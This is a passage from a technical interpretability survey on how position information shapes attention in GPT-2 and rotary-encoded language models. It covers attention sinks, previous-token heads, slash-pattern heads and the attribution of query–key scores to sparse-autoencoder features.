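Kim and colleagues then did the same subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, using 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Every layer they show except the first had a pattern of absolute position, most visible at the first few keys. This pattern varied by roughly ±1, while the scores were typically within ±10. The effect is still too large to ignore, because a difference of 1 in score multiplies an attention weight by about 2.7.

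This effect is better evidence than leakage that position reaches queries and keys through the residual stream, because it does not depend on the softmax denominator. Its absence in the first layer agrees with the derivation. However, the texts began at the start of documents, so introductory content may contribute to the effect. Averaging over all heads also makes it impossible to tell whether a few heads have a strong effect or many have a weak one.

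Some evidence suggests that rotary encoding discourages models from building representations of absolute position. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) describes rotary transformers in which a single head does most of the positional processing. Adding absolute position vectors to the input of such a model weakened this pattern in the first layer, but it returned in deeper ones. The paper concludes that rotary encoding suppresses other representations of position. The experiment shows that the model still relies on the rotary mechanism when it has an alternative, but the stream could still carry a weak absolute position signal like the one Kim and colleagues found.

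### The first token as a landmark

In both sets of measurements, the effects are strongest near the start of the text, where most models have an attention sink. Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the activation at the first position has about fourteen times the norm of a typical activation later in the text, which makes it easy for attention heads to pick out from any position.

A sink provides information about position only through heads whose attention weight on it changes along the text, as in the BOS-weight example. One of the strongest sinks in Qwen receives about 99% of a head's attention on average, so that weight can change little.

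If the sink belongs to the BOS token rather than to the first position, a text without BOS might lose its landmark. Ruscio and colleagues argue that the sink belongs to the token. When they moved BOS to position 8, the sink moved with it in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral. When they put a random uncommon token first, the sink at position 0 nearly vanished in Llama. But in the Llama run with BOS at position 8, the ordinary token at position 0 still received an average attention weight of 0.59 from the head that attended to it most, so the first position seems to matter as well.

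Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found a clearer difference between models. They measured how often a head gives more than 30% of its attention to the first position, averaged over heads and layers. Removing BOS lowered this share from 90% to 79% in Llama-3.2-1B, with almost all of the drop in the first two layers, and from 87% to 2% in Mistral. They think Mistral relies on the BOS token because its sliding window often hid the first position during training. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in three models and found a sink at both positions. The claim that sinks follow the token therefore holds for Mistral but is at most partly true for Llama.

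Peng and colleagues also explain how a model can recognise the first position without BOS. Suppose every value vector has the same component of size $\alpha$ along a common direction, plus an independent component that brings its length to one. A head with attention weights $p_j$ then produces an output $c$ with expected squared length

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_j p_j^2.$$

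The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector at full length. Later tokens average several value vectors, whose independent parts partly cancel, so their outputs are shorter. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

Position here affects only the spread of the attention output vectors, as in freshly initialised models without position encoding, so no single direction in the output encodes it. Peng and colleagues find that the next MLPs turn this difference in spread into a very large vector at position 0. After two blocks, that vector points in almost the same direction for every text, so an SAE placed after them could represent "first position" with one feature even in a model without BOS.

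Rotary encoding doesn't seem to cause the sink. Scores depend only on offsets, so renumbering the text to start at 100 would change no score and leave the sink in place. This counts against the proposal in *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) that the first token has an advantage because its rotation is zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained models with different encodings and found sinks in all of them. By its measure, heads attended strongly to the first token 18% of the time with rotary encoding, 20% with no encoding and 33% with absolute position vectors.

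### Position vectors from averages

Researchers using an older method look for position directly in the stream. They average the activation at, say, position 40 over thousands of texts. The content should mostly cancel, leaving whatever the texts share at that position. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with 32,000 texts in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They further trained versions of TinyLlama, a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters, with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no position encoding.

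After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct average vectors, but by the seventh layer, vectors at all positions were distinct. Dong and colleagues propose that the first tokens act as anchors from which later tokens get their position.

In the rotary model, removing the first four tokens' average activation vectors inside attention raised perplexity from 6.1 to 12.3. Removing only the difference between those vectors and the average over all positions raised perplexity above 1,000. The same removals at positions 4 to 256 had almost no effect.

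The smaller removal probably has the larger effect because of the attention sink. Without their average vectors, the first tokens contribute little when heads attend to them. If they keep the average over all positions, they look like ordinary tokens, and heads that attend to them by default write ordinary content into the residual stream. The experiment shows that the model needs its first tokens to differ from ordinary ones, but not that it uses exact position later in the text. Removing the average vectors from queries and keys also weakened the sinks and made attention less dependent on distance in the head and layer that Dong and colleagues show.

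Distinct averages can also be tiny compared with the activations they come from. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured their size. They subtracted the overall mean from the activations and divided the greatest strength of the position averages along any one direction by the corresponding figure for all the activations. A ratio of 1 means that position dominates the strongest direction, not that it accounts for all the variance. They also estimated how many directions the position averages effectively occupy. These are their results on OpenWebText:

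| Model | Point in the model | Relative size | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | input | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 | after six layers | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | input | 0.04 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | after one layer | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | after six layers | 0.15 | 1.0 |

The Llama input has no position vector, so its ratio of 0.04, spread over 52 directions, roughly indicates how much sampling noise and typical opening words contribute. After one layer, the ratio rises well above that level. GPT-2's two directions match the plane of its helix, and Llama's single direction at first looks like the positional direction that Ruscio and colleagues failed to isolate.

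The ratio more likely comes from a few very large activations. In Llama it stays between 0.146 and 0.154 from the first layer to the eleventh, as we would expect if the model added these activations once and carried them through later layers. The ratio after the first layer also varies with the kind of text, from 0.06 on Wikipedia to 0.22 on code, which we wouldn't expect from a pure position signal. Song and Zhong left out the first token, but similar sink activations at other early tokens would still dominate the averages.

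Position and content also overlap more in Llama. The average cosine similarity between position vectors and vectors for a text's topic is 0.19 to 0.32, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and about 0.1 expected by chance. This overlap would make it harder for an SAE to give position its own features. Repeating the averages without the first 25 tokens, and on random tokens as well as real text, would show how much of Llama's single direction changes gradually with position.

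## How previous-token heads work under each encoding

Previous-token heads do much the same job in GPT-2 and in rotary models, so they are convenient for comparing the two encodings. They need position information from the residual stream in GPT-2, but could work without it in a rotary model. The trained rotary heads that researchers have examined seem to come close to working without it.

### Shifting the position curve by one step

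In GPT-2's first layer, only the position–position term of the query–key score can favour the previous token at every position in every text. For it to do so, the entry at $j = i - 1$ in every row $i$ of that term's table must be the largest one not hidden by the causal mask.

The helix of position vectors lets a single rule fill in the whole table. Let $u_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ be the part of the position vector that circles in a plane. Suppose that the head's query–key matrix ignores the helix's centre, rotates this plane by an angle $\varphi$ and scales it by $A$. The score is then

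$$A\,u_i^\top \rho(\varphi)\,u_j = A\cos\big(\omega (j - i) + \varphi\big),$$

where $\rho(\varphi)$ is the rotation. With $\varphi = \omega$, the score peaks at $j = i - 1$ for every $i$. This is the "look back $N$ tokens" operation that a commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* had in mind, with $N = 1$.

However, the peak is extremely flat. GPT-2 small's helix takes about 512 tokens per turn, so $\omega$ is about 0.012, and the tokens on either side of the peak score only $0.000075A$ less. For the previous token to get two-thirds of the attention, $A$ would have to be about 18,500, whereas Kim and colleagues found that scores in current rotary models typically fall within ±10.

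A quarter turn works much better. With $\varphi = -90°$, the score is $A \sin(\omega(j - i))$, which rises by about $0.012A$ per token as $j$ approaches $i$. It keeps rising after $i$, but the mask hides those tokens, so the current token has the highest visible score. The head needs another term to suppress the current token. With that term, an $A$ of about 90 is enough to give the previous token two-thirds of the attention.

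The wave also has an earlier peak, three-quarters of a turn or about 384 tokens back, where the score would be higher than the previous token's. The helix's drift along its axis can keep the peak below that score by adding a further rise of $0.003A$ per token.

### What GPT-2 small does

An informal investigation from 2023 found the second scheme in several of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads. In heads 2.2 and 3.3 (numbered by layer, then head, both from 0), the attention scores before masking rise towards later tokens, with a dip at the current token. Once the mask removes everything after the current token, the previous token has the highest score. Head 3.3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined.

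The dip seems to come from content. These heads give low scores to tokens that resemble the current one, which rules out the current token itself. This also rules out the previous token when it is identical to the current one, and the heads do make mistakes on repeated tokens.

These heads don't simply use the position vector $p_i$ from the input. When the investigator averaged GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions shared one vector, the model's predictions and the attention patterns of its main previous-token heads hardly changed. To isolate the position information the heads do use, the investigator fed GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average activation, leaving only what varies with position. At layer 2, the result was another helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but with a different shape. Averaging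 this second helix in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly disrupted head 2.2.

The investigator suggests that some heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens and write new position information into the stream. This would explain why averaging the position vectors does no harm, since the mean of $p_0, \dots, p_i$ changes with every additional token even if the vectors change only every tenth token. The causal mask thus helps GPT-2 tell neighbouring positions apart, although the model has an exact vector for each of them.

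Head 4.11 is much sharper than the others and puts about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on everything else. Its scores peak at the previous token itself, before any masking. Averaging the position information just before layer 4 did little damage to the head, but preventing every fifth token from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 broke its pattern. The head therefore depends on the output of earlier previous-token heads.

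The earlier heads could give each token a copy of its predecessor's position or content, and head 4.11 could then attend to the token that matches the copy. Blocking the earlier heads removes both kinds of copy, so this experiment can't show which one head 4.11 uses. The head performs worse when two consecutive tokens are identical, which suggests that it matches partly on content. If so, a list of features for this head might contain few position features even though GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings.

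### Kernels for all of GPT-2's heads

*Positional kernels of attention heads* gives a method for measuring the effect of position on every head in GPT-2. It assumes that each key is a sum of a position part and a content part, $k_j = P_j + E_j$. The exponentiated score is then a product of two factors,

$$\exp\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d} = \exp\frac{q_i^\top P_j}{\sqrt d}\,\cdot\,\exp\frac{q_i^\top E_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

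The positional kernel is the first factor, normalised to sum to one over the visible tokens. In the first layer, it is the attention pattern the head would have if the same token were at every position.

The split is exact in the first layer, apart from the effect of normalisation. For later layers, the post estimates $P_j$ by averaging the keys at position $j$ over about 500 texts. It treats this estimate as a heuristic, partly because later layers also encode things like a token's sentence number, which a fixed vector per position can't represent.

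Most kernels are local, slowly decaying or nearly uniform. In the first layer, heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 are local. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten seemed to matter more for heads 0.4 and 0.7 than for the other first-layer heads. No earlier attention layer supplies them with finer position information, so they have to rely on $p_i$ itself.

The kernels are much the same for different queries, and the local ones shift with the query's position. A query contains the current token's content as well as its position, so a kernel could change with every token. The kernels' stability suggests that the positions these heads favour depend mainly on the position–position term and much less on the current token's content.

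Local kernels are common in layers 2 to 4, where GPT-2's previous-token heads are. But a local kernel covers around five tokens and may not single out the previous one. It also includes only the position part of the key. If head 2.2 suppresses the current token because of its content, its kernel will omit that effect and peak at the current token. A kernel can therefore show that position narrows attention to a few nearby tokens without explaining how the head attends to one of them in particular.

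### A rotary head that ignores its input

A rotary head can attend to the previous token using the same query and the same key for every token. Call them $q$ and $k$, and let $\delta = i - j$ be the offset. In each pair of coordinates $\ell$, the rotation changes the angle between query and key by $\theta_\ell$ per token of distance, so the score is a sum of cosines:

$$s(\delta) = \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell\,\delta - \alpha_\ell), \qquad A_\ell = \frac{\|q^{(\ell)}\|\,\|k^{(\ell)}\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

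Here $q^{(\ell)}$ and $k^{(\ell)}$ are the two coordinates of the query and key in pair $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the angle by which the key is ahead of the query before the rotation. If $\alpha_\ell = \theta_\ell$ in every pair, all the cosines peak at offset 1.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) uses this construction to prove that a rotary head can put arbitrarily close to all of its attention on the previous token, for texts up to any fixed length, if the vectors have large enough norms. The paper also proves that a single head without position encoding can't do this. In a text of BOS followed by the same word twice, the two copies have the same key, so neither can get more than half of the attention. This proof covers only a head working alone, and several layers together may still be able to attend to the previous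 token with the help of the causal mask.

A worked example shows why a head needs several pairs. Take one pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token and one with 0.1, each with amplitude 4 and with its peak at offset 1:

$$s(\delta) = 4\cos(\delta - 1) + 4\cos\big(0.1(\delta - 1)\big).$$

The last column of the table adds a third pair, with a frequency of 0.316 and the same amplitude.

| Offset | Score with two pairs | Score with three pairs |
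|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

With two pairs, the previous token has the highest score, but the score at offset 7 is nearly as high because the fast pair has almost completed a full rotation there. For a query with 20 tokens before it, the previous token gets about half of the attention and the token at offset 7 gets about a fifth. In a longer text, both pairs almost exactly realign at offset 64. The third pair is misaligned at offsets 7 and 64, which lowers their scores relative to the previous token's.

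The fast pair produces almost all of the score difference between the previous token and its immediate neighbours. It lowers the neighbours' scores by 1.84, while the pairs at 0.316 and 0.1 lower them by 0.20 and 0.02. GPT-2's helix is about 80 times slower than the fast pair, and at an amplitude of 4 it would lower them by only 0.0003. A rotary head can therefore directly favour the previous token, whereas GPT-2's early heads have to combine a slope, the mask and a penalty on the current token.

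The amplitudes in the example are realistic. Barbero and colleagues studied a Gemma 7B head that attends to the current token by the same mechanism, and found that the pairs had lengths of at most about 10. Gemma's queries and keys have 256 coordinates, so the amplitude is the product of two such lengths divided by $\sqrt{256}$, which is at most about 6.

### The same pattern on random tokens

Trained rotary models contain many heads that behave roughly like this construction. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied them in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They call a head slash-dominant at offset $\Delta$ if its average attention weight at that offset is at least 0.1:

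$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N - \Delta}\sum_{i = \Delta + 1}^{N} a_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right] \ge 0.1,$$

where $N$ is the length of the prompt. (The name refers to the diagonal line that such a head produces in a plot of its attention weights.) They measured the average on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a collection of long documents and questions, cutting each prompt to 6,000 tokens and leaving out the first four positions because of attention sinks.

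The threshold for slash-dominance is low for a previous-token head. A head that spread its attention evenly over the last ten tokens would meet it at all ten offsets. In Gemma, 39 of the 448 heads are slash-dominant at offset 1, but only one of them gives the previous token more than half of its attention.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The pattern persisted in nearly all heads. The table shows five of the strongest heads at offset 1, with the previous token's average attention weight on both kinds of prompt. The next two columns give the share of the queries' and keys' squared length that lies along a single direction before rotation. The last column gives the attention weight after Cheng and colleagues left some of the fastest pairs unrotated.

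| Head | Real text | Random tokens | Queries, one direction | Keys, one direction | Fast pairs unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 19.13 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Llama 14.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 21.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Most of these heads attend more to the previous token in random text than in real text, probably because real text contains more tokens whose content also attracts them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. But most heads in the same models don't have the pattern, so the random-token test supports a slightly narrower claim, that it's built into the trained weights of these heads.

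### Nearly constant queries and keys

In each model's slash-dominant heads, the queries, the keys or both have on average more than 90% of their squared length along one direction. The residual stream that these heads read is far more varied, with only 17% to 34% of its squared length along a single direction for the heads in the table. The query and key matrices must therefore pick out something that all tokens share and discard most of the rest.

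Cheng and colleagues traced this shared part to the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning they all make about the same angle with a common axis. Each embedding therefore has a similar component along the axis, and these heads amplify this component. The projections onto the amplified direction vary very little between tokens in Gemma and moderately in Llama.

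In Qwen, the shared part comes from large biases in the queries and keys. Head 0.6 shows this clearly. Without the biases, accounting for 95% of the squared length of a token's key takes about 73 directions on average. With them, 99.9% of the keys' squared length lies along one direction. (One sentence in the paper describes the biases as the smaller part, which contradicts its own conclusion and seems to be a slip.)

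Biases have a very different effect here than in GPT-2, where softmax cancels the key bias. In a rotary model, the two biases together add the term

$$\frac{b_Q^\top R(j - i)\, b_K}{\sqrt d},$$

which depends on the offset. A rotary head could thus have query and key matrices of zero and still attend to the previous token in every text. With its query and key matrices set to zero, a GPT-2 head would attend equally to all visible tokens.

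The claim that content contributes almost nothing to these heads is somewhat too strong. If 90% of a query's squared length lies along one direction, the remaining part is still a third as long as the shared part. In Qwen's head 21.15, 29% of the keys' squared length lies outside the main direction. Writing each key as $k_j = \bar k + e_j$, with a shared part $\bar k$, gives

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\bar q^\top R(j-i)\,\bar k}{\sqrt d} + \frac{\bar q^\top R(j-i)\, e_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

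The first term is the sum of cosines, and the second varies with the attended token. The difference between real and random text suggests that the second term has a noticeable effect, although the first sets the overall pattern.

The cone and the biases also directly explain only the first layer. Attention and MLPs have changed the residual stream by the time it reaches deeper layers, and Cheng and colleagues don't trace the shared component there. Qwen's biases could have the same effect at any depth, but Gemma and Llama would need a shared component in their later activations.

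### Fast pairs and slow pairs

If these heads behave like the worked example, their fastest pairs should matter most. Barbero and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 7B by measuring the average length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can contribute to the score. In most heads, the length is concentrated in the slow pairs. These barely change over short distances, so they suit matching by content. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, and they are probably the heads that Cheng and colleagues number 0.4 and 0.7.

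Length only sets an upper limit, so the ablation by Cheng and colleagues is stronger evidence. They divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow bands and left six pairs unrotated in one band at a time. If the queries and keys are constant, an unrotated pair adds the same amount to the attention score at every offset. Softmax cancels that amount, so the head loses the information from that pair and little else. In Gemma's head 0.7, the attention weight on the previous token fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the six fast pairs were unrotated, but didn't change noticeably when pairs in the other bands were. The Llama and Qwen heads in the table also lost most of their pattern only when the fast pairs were unrotated.

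Gemma's head 19.13 doesn't fit this pattern. Its weight fell from 0.364 to 0.282 whichever of the three bands was unrotated. Because the drops are identical to three decimals, they are unlikely to be an effect of frequency and may come from a difference in how the paper computed the original and ablated values. The clear evidence for Gemma at offset 1 is therefore limited to the first layer.

Some heads also have faint lines at very large offsets. In Qwen, head 0.7 is slash-dominant at offsets 1 and 2, but it also gives an average weight of at least 0.001 to several offsets between 912 and 939. That is about five times the weight each token would get from uniform attention over 5,000 tokens. These lines could be coincidences like the one at offset 64 in the example, where several cosines realign. They don't necessarily mean that attending to a token 937 places back is useful.

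Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce such heads in a simplified two-layer rotary model without MLPs. The model's task is to find an earlier example that matches a question and report that example's label. Gradient descent first turns the first layer into a previous-token head, and the second layer then learns the matching. The proof assumes that all embeddings share a constant part and that the cosines of the faster pairs add up to a sharp peak. It shows that these conditions are sufficient, but not why large models come to meet them.

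### What carries the pattern

In GPT-2, previous-token heads rely on position vectors, either directly or after earlier heads have processed them. A dictionary can therefore contain features for both the attending and the attended position. But the range-like features at GPT-2's input may be too coarse to explain a previous-token head. For example, a feature that covers positions 40 to 50 is active at tokens 42, 43 and 44, so the fact that it's active can't explain why token 44 attends to token 43 instead of token 42. The explanation would have to come from small differences in activation within the range, or from several overlapping features.

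In rotary models, the previous-token pattern comes from a constant component in the queries and keys together with the rotation. A dictionary can absorb this component into its bias instead of giving it a feature, so query–key attribution has to count it as a separate term. In the first layer, the constant component is the only source of a preference for offset 1 that holds for every token. In deeper layers, positional information that has leaked back into the residual stream could also contribute. To test whether the constant component is enough in a deeper head, one could replace each query and key with its average over many tokens and positions, then check whether the previous-token pattern remains.

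Some rotary heads use both content and position. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. The head seems to use fast pairs to detect an apostrophe at offset 1 and slow pairs to attend to BOS from any distance. A dictionary feature for the apostrophe could explain what the head matches, but the restriction to offset 1 would still come from the rotation.

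## Attributing attention scores to features under each encoding

A frozen-attention attribution graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did under either encoding. In GPT-2, position features may still appear in the graph, but they show only the effect of position information after a head has attended. In a rotary model, position acts mainly through the attention weights. The two encodings give different results once researchers also try to explain the query–key scores.

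### Multiplying out a query–key score

Kamath and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and use it to write the stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_m f_{im}\, g_m + c + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $f_{im}$ is the activation of feature $m$, $g_m$ its direction, $c$ the dictionary's bias and $\varepsilon_i$ the reconstruction error. They substitute this sum on both sides of the score and multiply out. Each product of a query-side part and a key-side part is one term, the terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher reads them in order of size. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already multiplied pairs of features in this way. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge in the attribution graph passes through each head, which tells them which scores need explaining.

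They write out the method for attention without rotation and note that it extends to other kinds. For a rotary head, the rotation goes between the two sides. Let $\delta = i - j$ be the offset, and collect everything constant into $\bar q = W_Q c + b_Q$ and $\bar k = W_K c + b_K$. With $u_m = W_Q g_m$ and $w_n = W_K g_n$ for the features as the head reads them, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\underbrace{\bar q^\top R(-\delta)\,\bar k}_{\text{constant–constant}} + \underbrace{\sum_m f_{im}\, u_m^\top R(-\delta)\,\bar k}_{\text{feature–constant}} + \underbrace{\sum_n f_{jn}\, \bar q^\top R(-\delta)\, w_n}_{\text{constant–feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m,n} f_{im} f_{jn}\, u_m^\top R(-\delta)\, w_n}_{\text{feature–feature}}\Big)$$

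plus the terms that involve an error. (If the model normalises the stream first, the recorded normalisation factors scale the features, the bias $c$ and the errors.) Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, derive the same four-way split for Pythia, which has both rotation and biases, using the whole residual stream where this formula has features.

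GPT-2 has no rotation, so $R(-\delta)$ drops out. The constant–constant and feature–constant terms are then the same for every key, apart from the effect of normalisation, so a researcher can omit both from the list with almost no loss. In a rotary model, both terms depend on the offset, so they can shift attention from one key to another.

### What the Aunt Sally example leaves open

In the prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues traced the heads that copy information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally". They found that these heads' scores came mainly from interactions between query-side features for first names and key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

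This explains why a name attends to a title but not why it attends to its own title. Kamath and colleagues note that they ignored position, and that when a text has several titled names, "Sally" should attend to the most recent title. They leave the question for later work. Their prompt isn't enough to settle it, because the first "Sally" has only one title before it, at offset 1. A head that matched names to titles at any distance and a head that attended to the previous token would both attend to "Aunt".

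Suppose that in the text "Uncle Bob met Aunt Sally" the title feature is equally active on "Uncle" and "Aunt". In a model without rotation, its interaction with the name feature on "Sally" can't favour "Aunt", so any preference for "Aunt" has to come from other terms. In a rotary model, the same pair of features can contribute different amounts at the two offsets. The pair would then look like a content match in the list of feature pairs, even where its effect depended on distance.

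Kamath and colleagues include constant components, which matter in some of their examples. In a multiple-choice question, the constant part of the query interacts with key-side features for correct answers, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the current token is. This interaction is a constant–feature term, the only kind of constant term that still matters without rotation.

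### Pairs of position features in GPT-2

At GPT-2's input, the SAE separates position from tokens almost completely, so the position–position term of the score becomes a block of feature pairs. About 50 position features give at most 2,500 pairs, which have to produce scores for the 8,256 combinations of query and key position that the causal mask allows within 128 tokens.

Since most of the features cover a range of positions, a preference for offset 1 over offset 2 could come from graded overlaps between them. Suppose that one feature is centred on position 40 and another on position 45, and that one fades evenly as the other grows:

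| Key position | Feature centred on 40 | Feature centred on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 43 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 44 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the query at position 44 adds $\alpha$ to the score per unit of the earlier feature and $\beta$ per unit of the later one. Position 43 then scores $0.2(\beta - \alpha)$ more than position 42, so a difference of 2 requires $\beta - \alpha = 10$. But position 44 scores higher than position 43 by the same amount, so the current token gets the highest score. Two features that overlap in this way can produce a slope but not a peak at the previous token. Another term has to lower the current token's score, as content seems to do in GPT-2's heads 2.2 and 3.3. Real position features follow the crests of waves, so they could produce a slight peak, but probably not a sharp one.

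The preference could also be in the error terms. A single feature midway between two neighbouring position vectors can leave as little as 0.5% of their squared length unexplained. But it has the same activation at both positions, so only the errors distinguish the two keys. If the head's weights amplify that small difference, the list attributes the head's entire preference to error, even if the dictionary is accurate by the usual measure.

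This account is inferred from the shape of the features at GPT-2's input, not from an attribution experiment. It applies most directly to heads in the first layer. GPT-2's best-known previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 4 and read position information that earlier layers have changed, so a dictionary trained there might divide the positions more finely or more coarsely. For Bloom's SAEs, the list would also be unreliable beyond the 128 positions in their training texts.

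### A dictionary trained on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a dictionary to explain attention patterns. They wanted to know which key features matter to which query features, and to ignore variation that has no effect. Much of the variation in scores is of this kind, because softmax turns all the low scores into weights near zero.

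The study covered layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. At each layer, one encoder–decoder read the normalised residual stream and produced the queries for all the heads, and another produced the keys. The main training objective was to match the model's attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors. Each network had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active on a typical token. Multiplying the two decoders gave a table with an entry for every combination of query feature, key feature and head, about 69 million in all. A second round of training learned a mask that removed more than 99.9% of the entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000 that mattered for the pattern.

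Training a dictionary on the attention pattern should capture position better than training it on reconstruction. An ordinary SAE can leave out a difference of 0.5% of the squared length with little increase in reconstruction error, but if a head uses that difference to pick the previous token, a dictionary trained on the pattern has to represent it. In a brief earlier attempt, Wynroe and Sharkey had trained for reconstruction and needed about 16,000 features to get comparably good patterns. They took this as further evidence that much of what the residual stream contains doesn't affect attention.

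At layer 2, where head 2.2 attends mainly to the previous token, only 144 query features and 524 key features remained in use after training. Wynroe and Sharkey's examples concern names, dates, social-media prompts and BOS, so it is unclear which features carried position. A commenter on the post asked about this and worried that the dictionaries might learn "semi-local codes" that mix position with meaning. The commenter thought position should get special treatment even if it separated cleanly, because turning it into features probably makes it harder to interpret. The commenter added that special treatment would be easy in Shortformer and rotary models because they don't add position to the residual stream.

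A rotary model gets position mainly from the rotation of queries and keys, although some position returns to the stream after the first layer. Accounting for the rotation would change the attribution method. For GPT-2, Wynroe and Sharkey needed only one constant term besides the table, the interaction between key features and the bias of the query network. A rotary version would also need the feature–constant and constant–constant terms, because softmax no longer cancels them. Each entry in the table would also become a function of offset. A head with 64 coordinates has 32 rotating pairs, and each pair needs one cosine and one sine coefficient, so every entry would grow from one number to 64. This is manageable for 50,000 surviving entries, but the full table of 69 million would need over four billion numbers, and Wynroe and Sharkey were already concerned about the table's size in larger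 models.

### A rotary score with one frequency

A small example shows how much of a rotary score a list of feature pairs can miss. Suppose a head has a single pair of coordinates that turns by one radian per token, and its scores omit the factor $1/\sqrt d$. The constant query is $(2, 0)$. The constant key also has length 2 but points one radian ahead, so the two contribute $4\cos(\delta - 1)$ at offset $\delta$ and align at offset 1. One feature is active on each side and adds $(0.5, 0)$ to the query or the key. These features are a quarter as long as the constants, which roughly matches the nearly constant queries and keys that Cheng and colleagues measured in trained heads.

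Every token in this text has the same key before rotation, so without the rotation all the scores would be equal.

| Term | Formula | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 1 minus offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant–constant | $4\cos(\delta - 1)$ | 2.16 | 4.00 | 2.16 | 1.84 |
| Feature–constant | $\cos(\delta - 1)$ | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Constant–feature | $\cos\delta$ | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 |
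| Feature–feature | $0.25\cos\delta$ | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 3.95 | 5.68 | 2.18 | 3.49 |

The feature pair contributes 0.14 of the score of 5.68 at offset 1. The previous token scores 3.49 higher than the token before it, and the feature pair contributes only 0.24 of that difference, while the constants alone contribute 1.84. A list of feature pairs therefore omits 93% of the difference.

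The previous token's attention score exceeds the current token's by 1.72, but the pair contributes −0.11 to this difference because its contribution is largest at offset 0. A researcher who saw only the pair's contribution of 0.14 at offset 1 could conclude that it helps the head attend to the previous token, when it slightly favours the current one.

Attention weights show the same pattern when terms are removed from the score and the softmax is recomputed. With three visible tokens, the previous token gets a weight of 0.827. It gets 0.835 without the feature–feature term and 0.759 with both features removed entirely. Without the constant–constant term, its weight falls to 0.432 and the current token becomes the most attended.

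The proportions depend on the lengths chosen for the example. If the features were as long as the constants, the feature pair would matter as much as the constant–constant term. The result would also be quite different for a head that matches content through slowly rotating pairs of coordinates, because its feature pairs would contribute nearly the same amount at every nearby offset.

### Replacing the attention layer

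Another approach replaces attention with simpler units and explains those instead. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report several attempts, which they call preliminary, in *Progress on Attention*. Their multitoken transcoders have features that move between tokens using weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. These features make the information that attention carries readable, but the transcoders can't explain how the attention patterns form because they take those patterns from the original model.

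To study the patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues also encoded a head's queries and keys into matched features, so that each query feature interacts only with its matching key feature. In the simplest version, a feature contributes the product of one number for the query and one for the key. They could not find a version that matched the original patterns closely with reasonably few active features, and suspected that this form was too limited.

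Position gives one reason to expect this difficulty, though Jermyn and colleagues don't discuss it. Even a single wave in the offset needs two such products:

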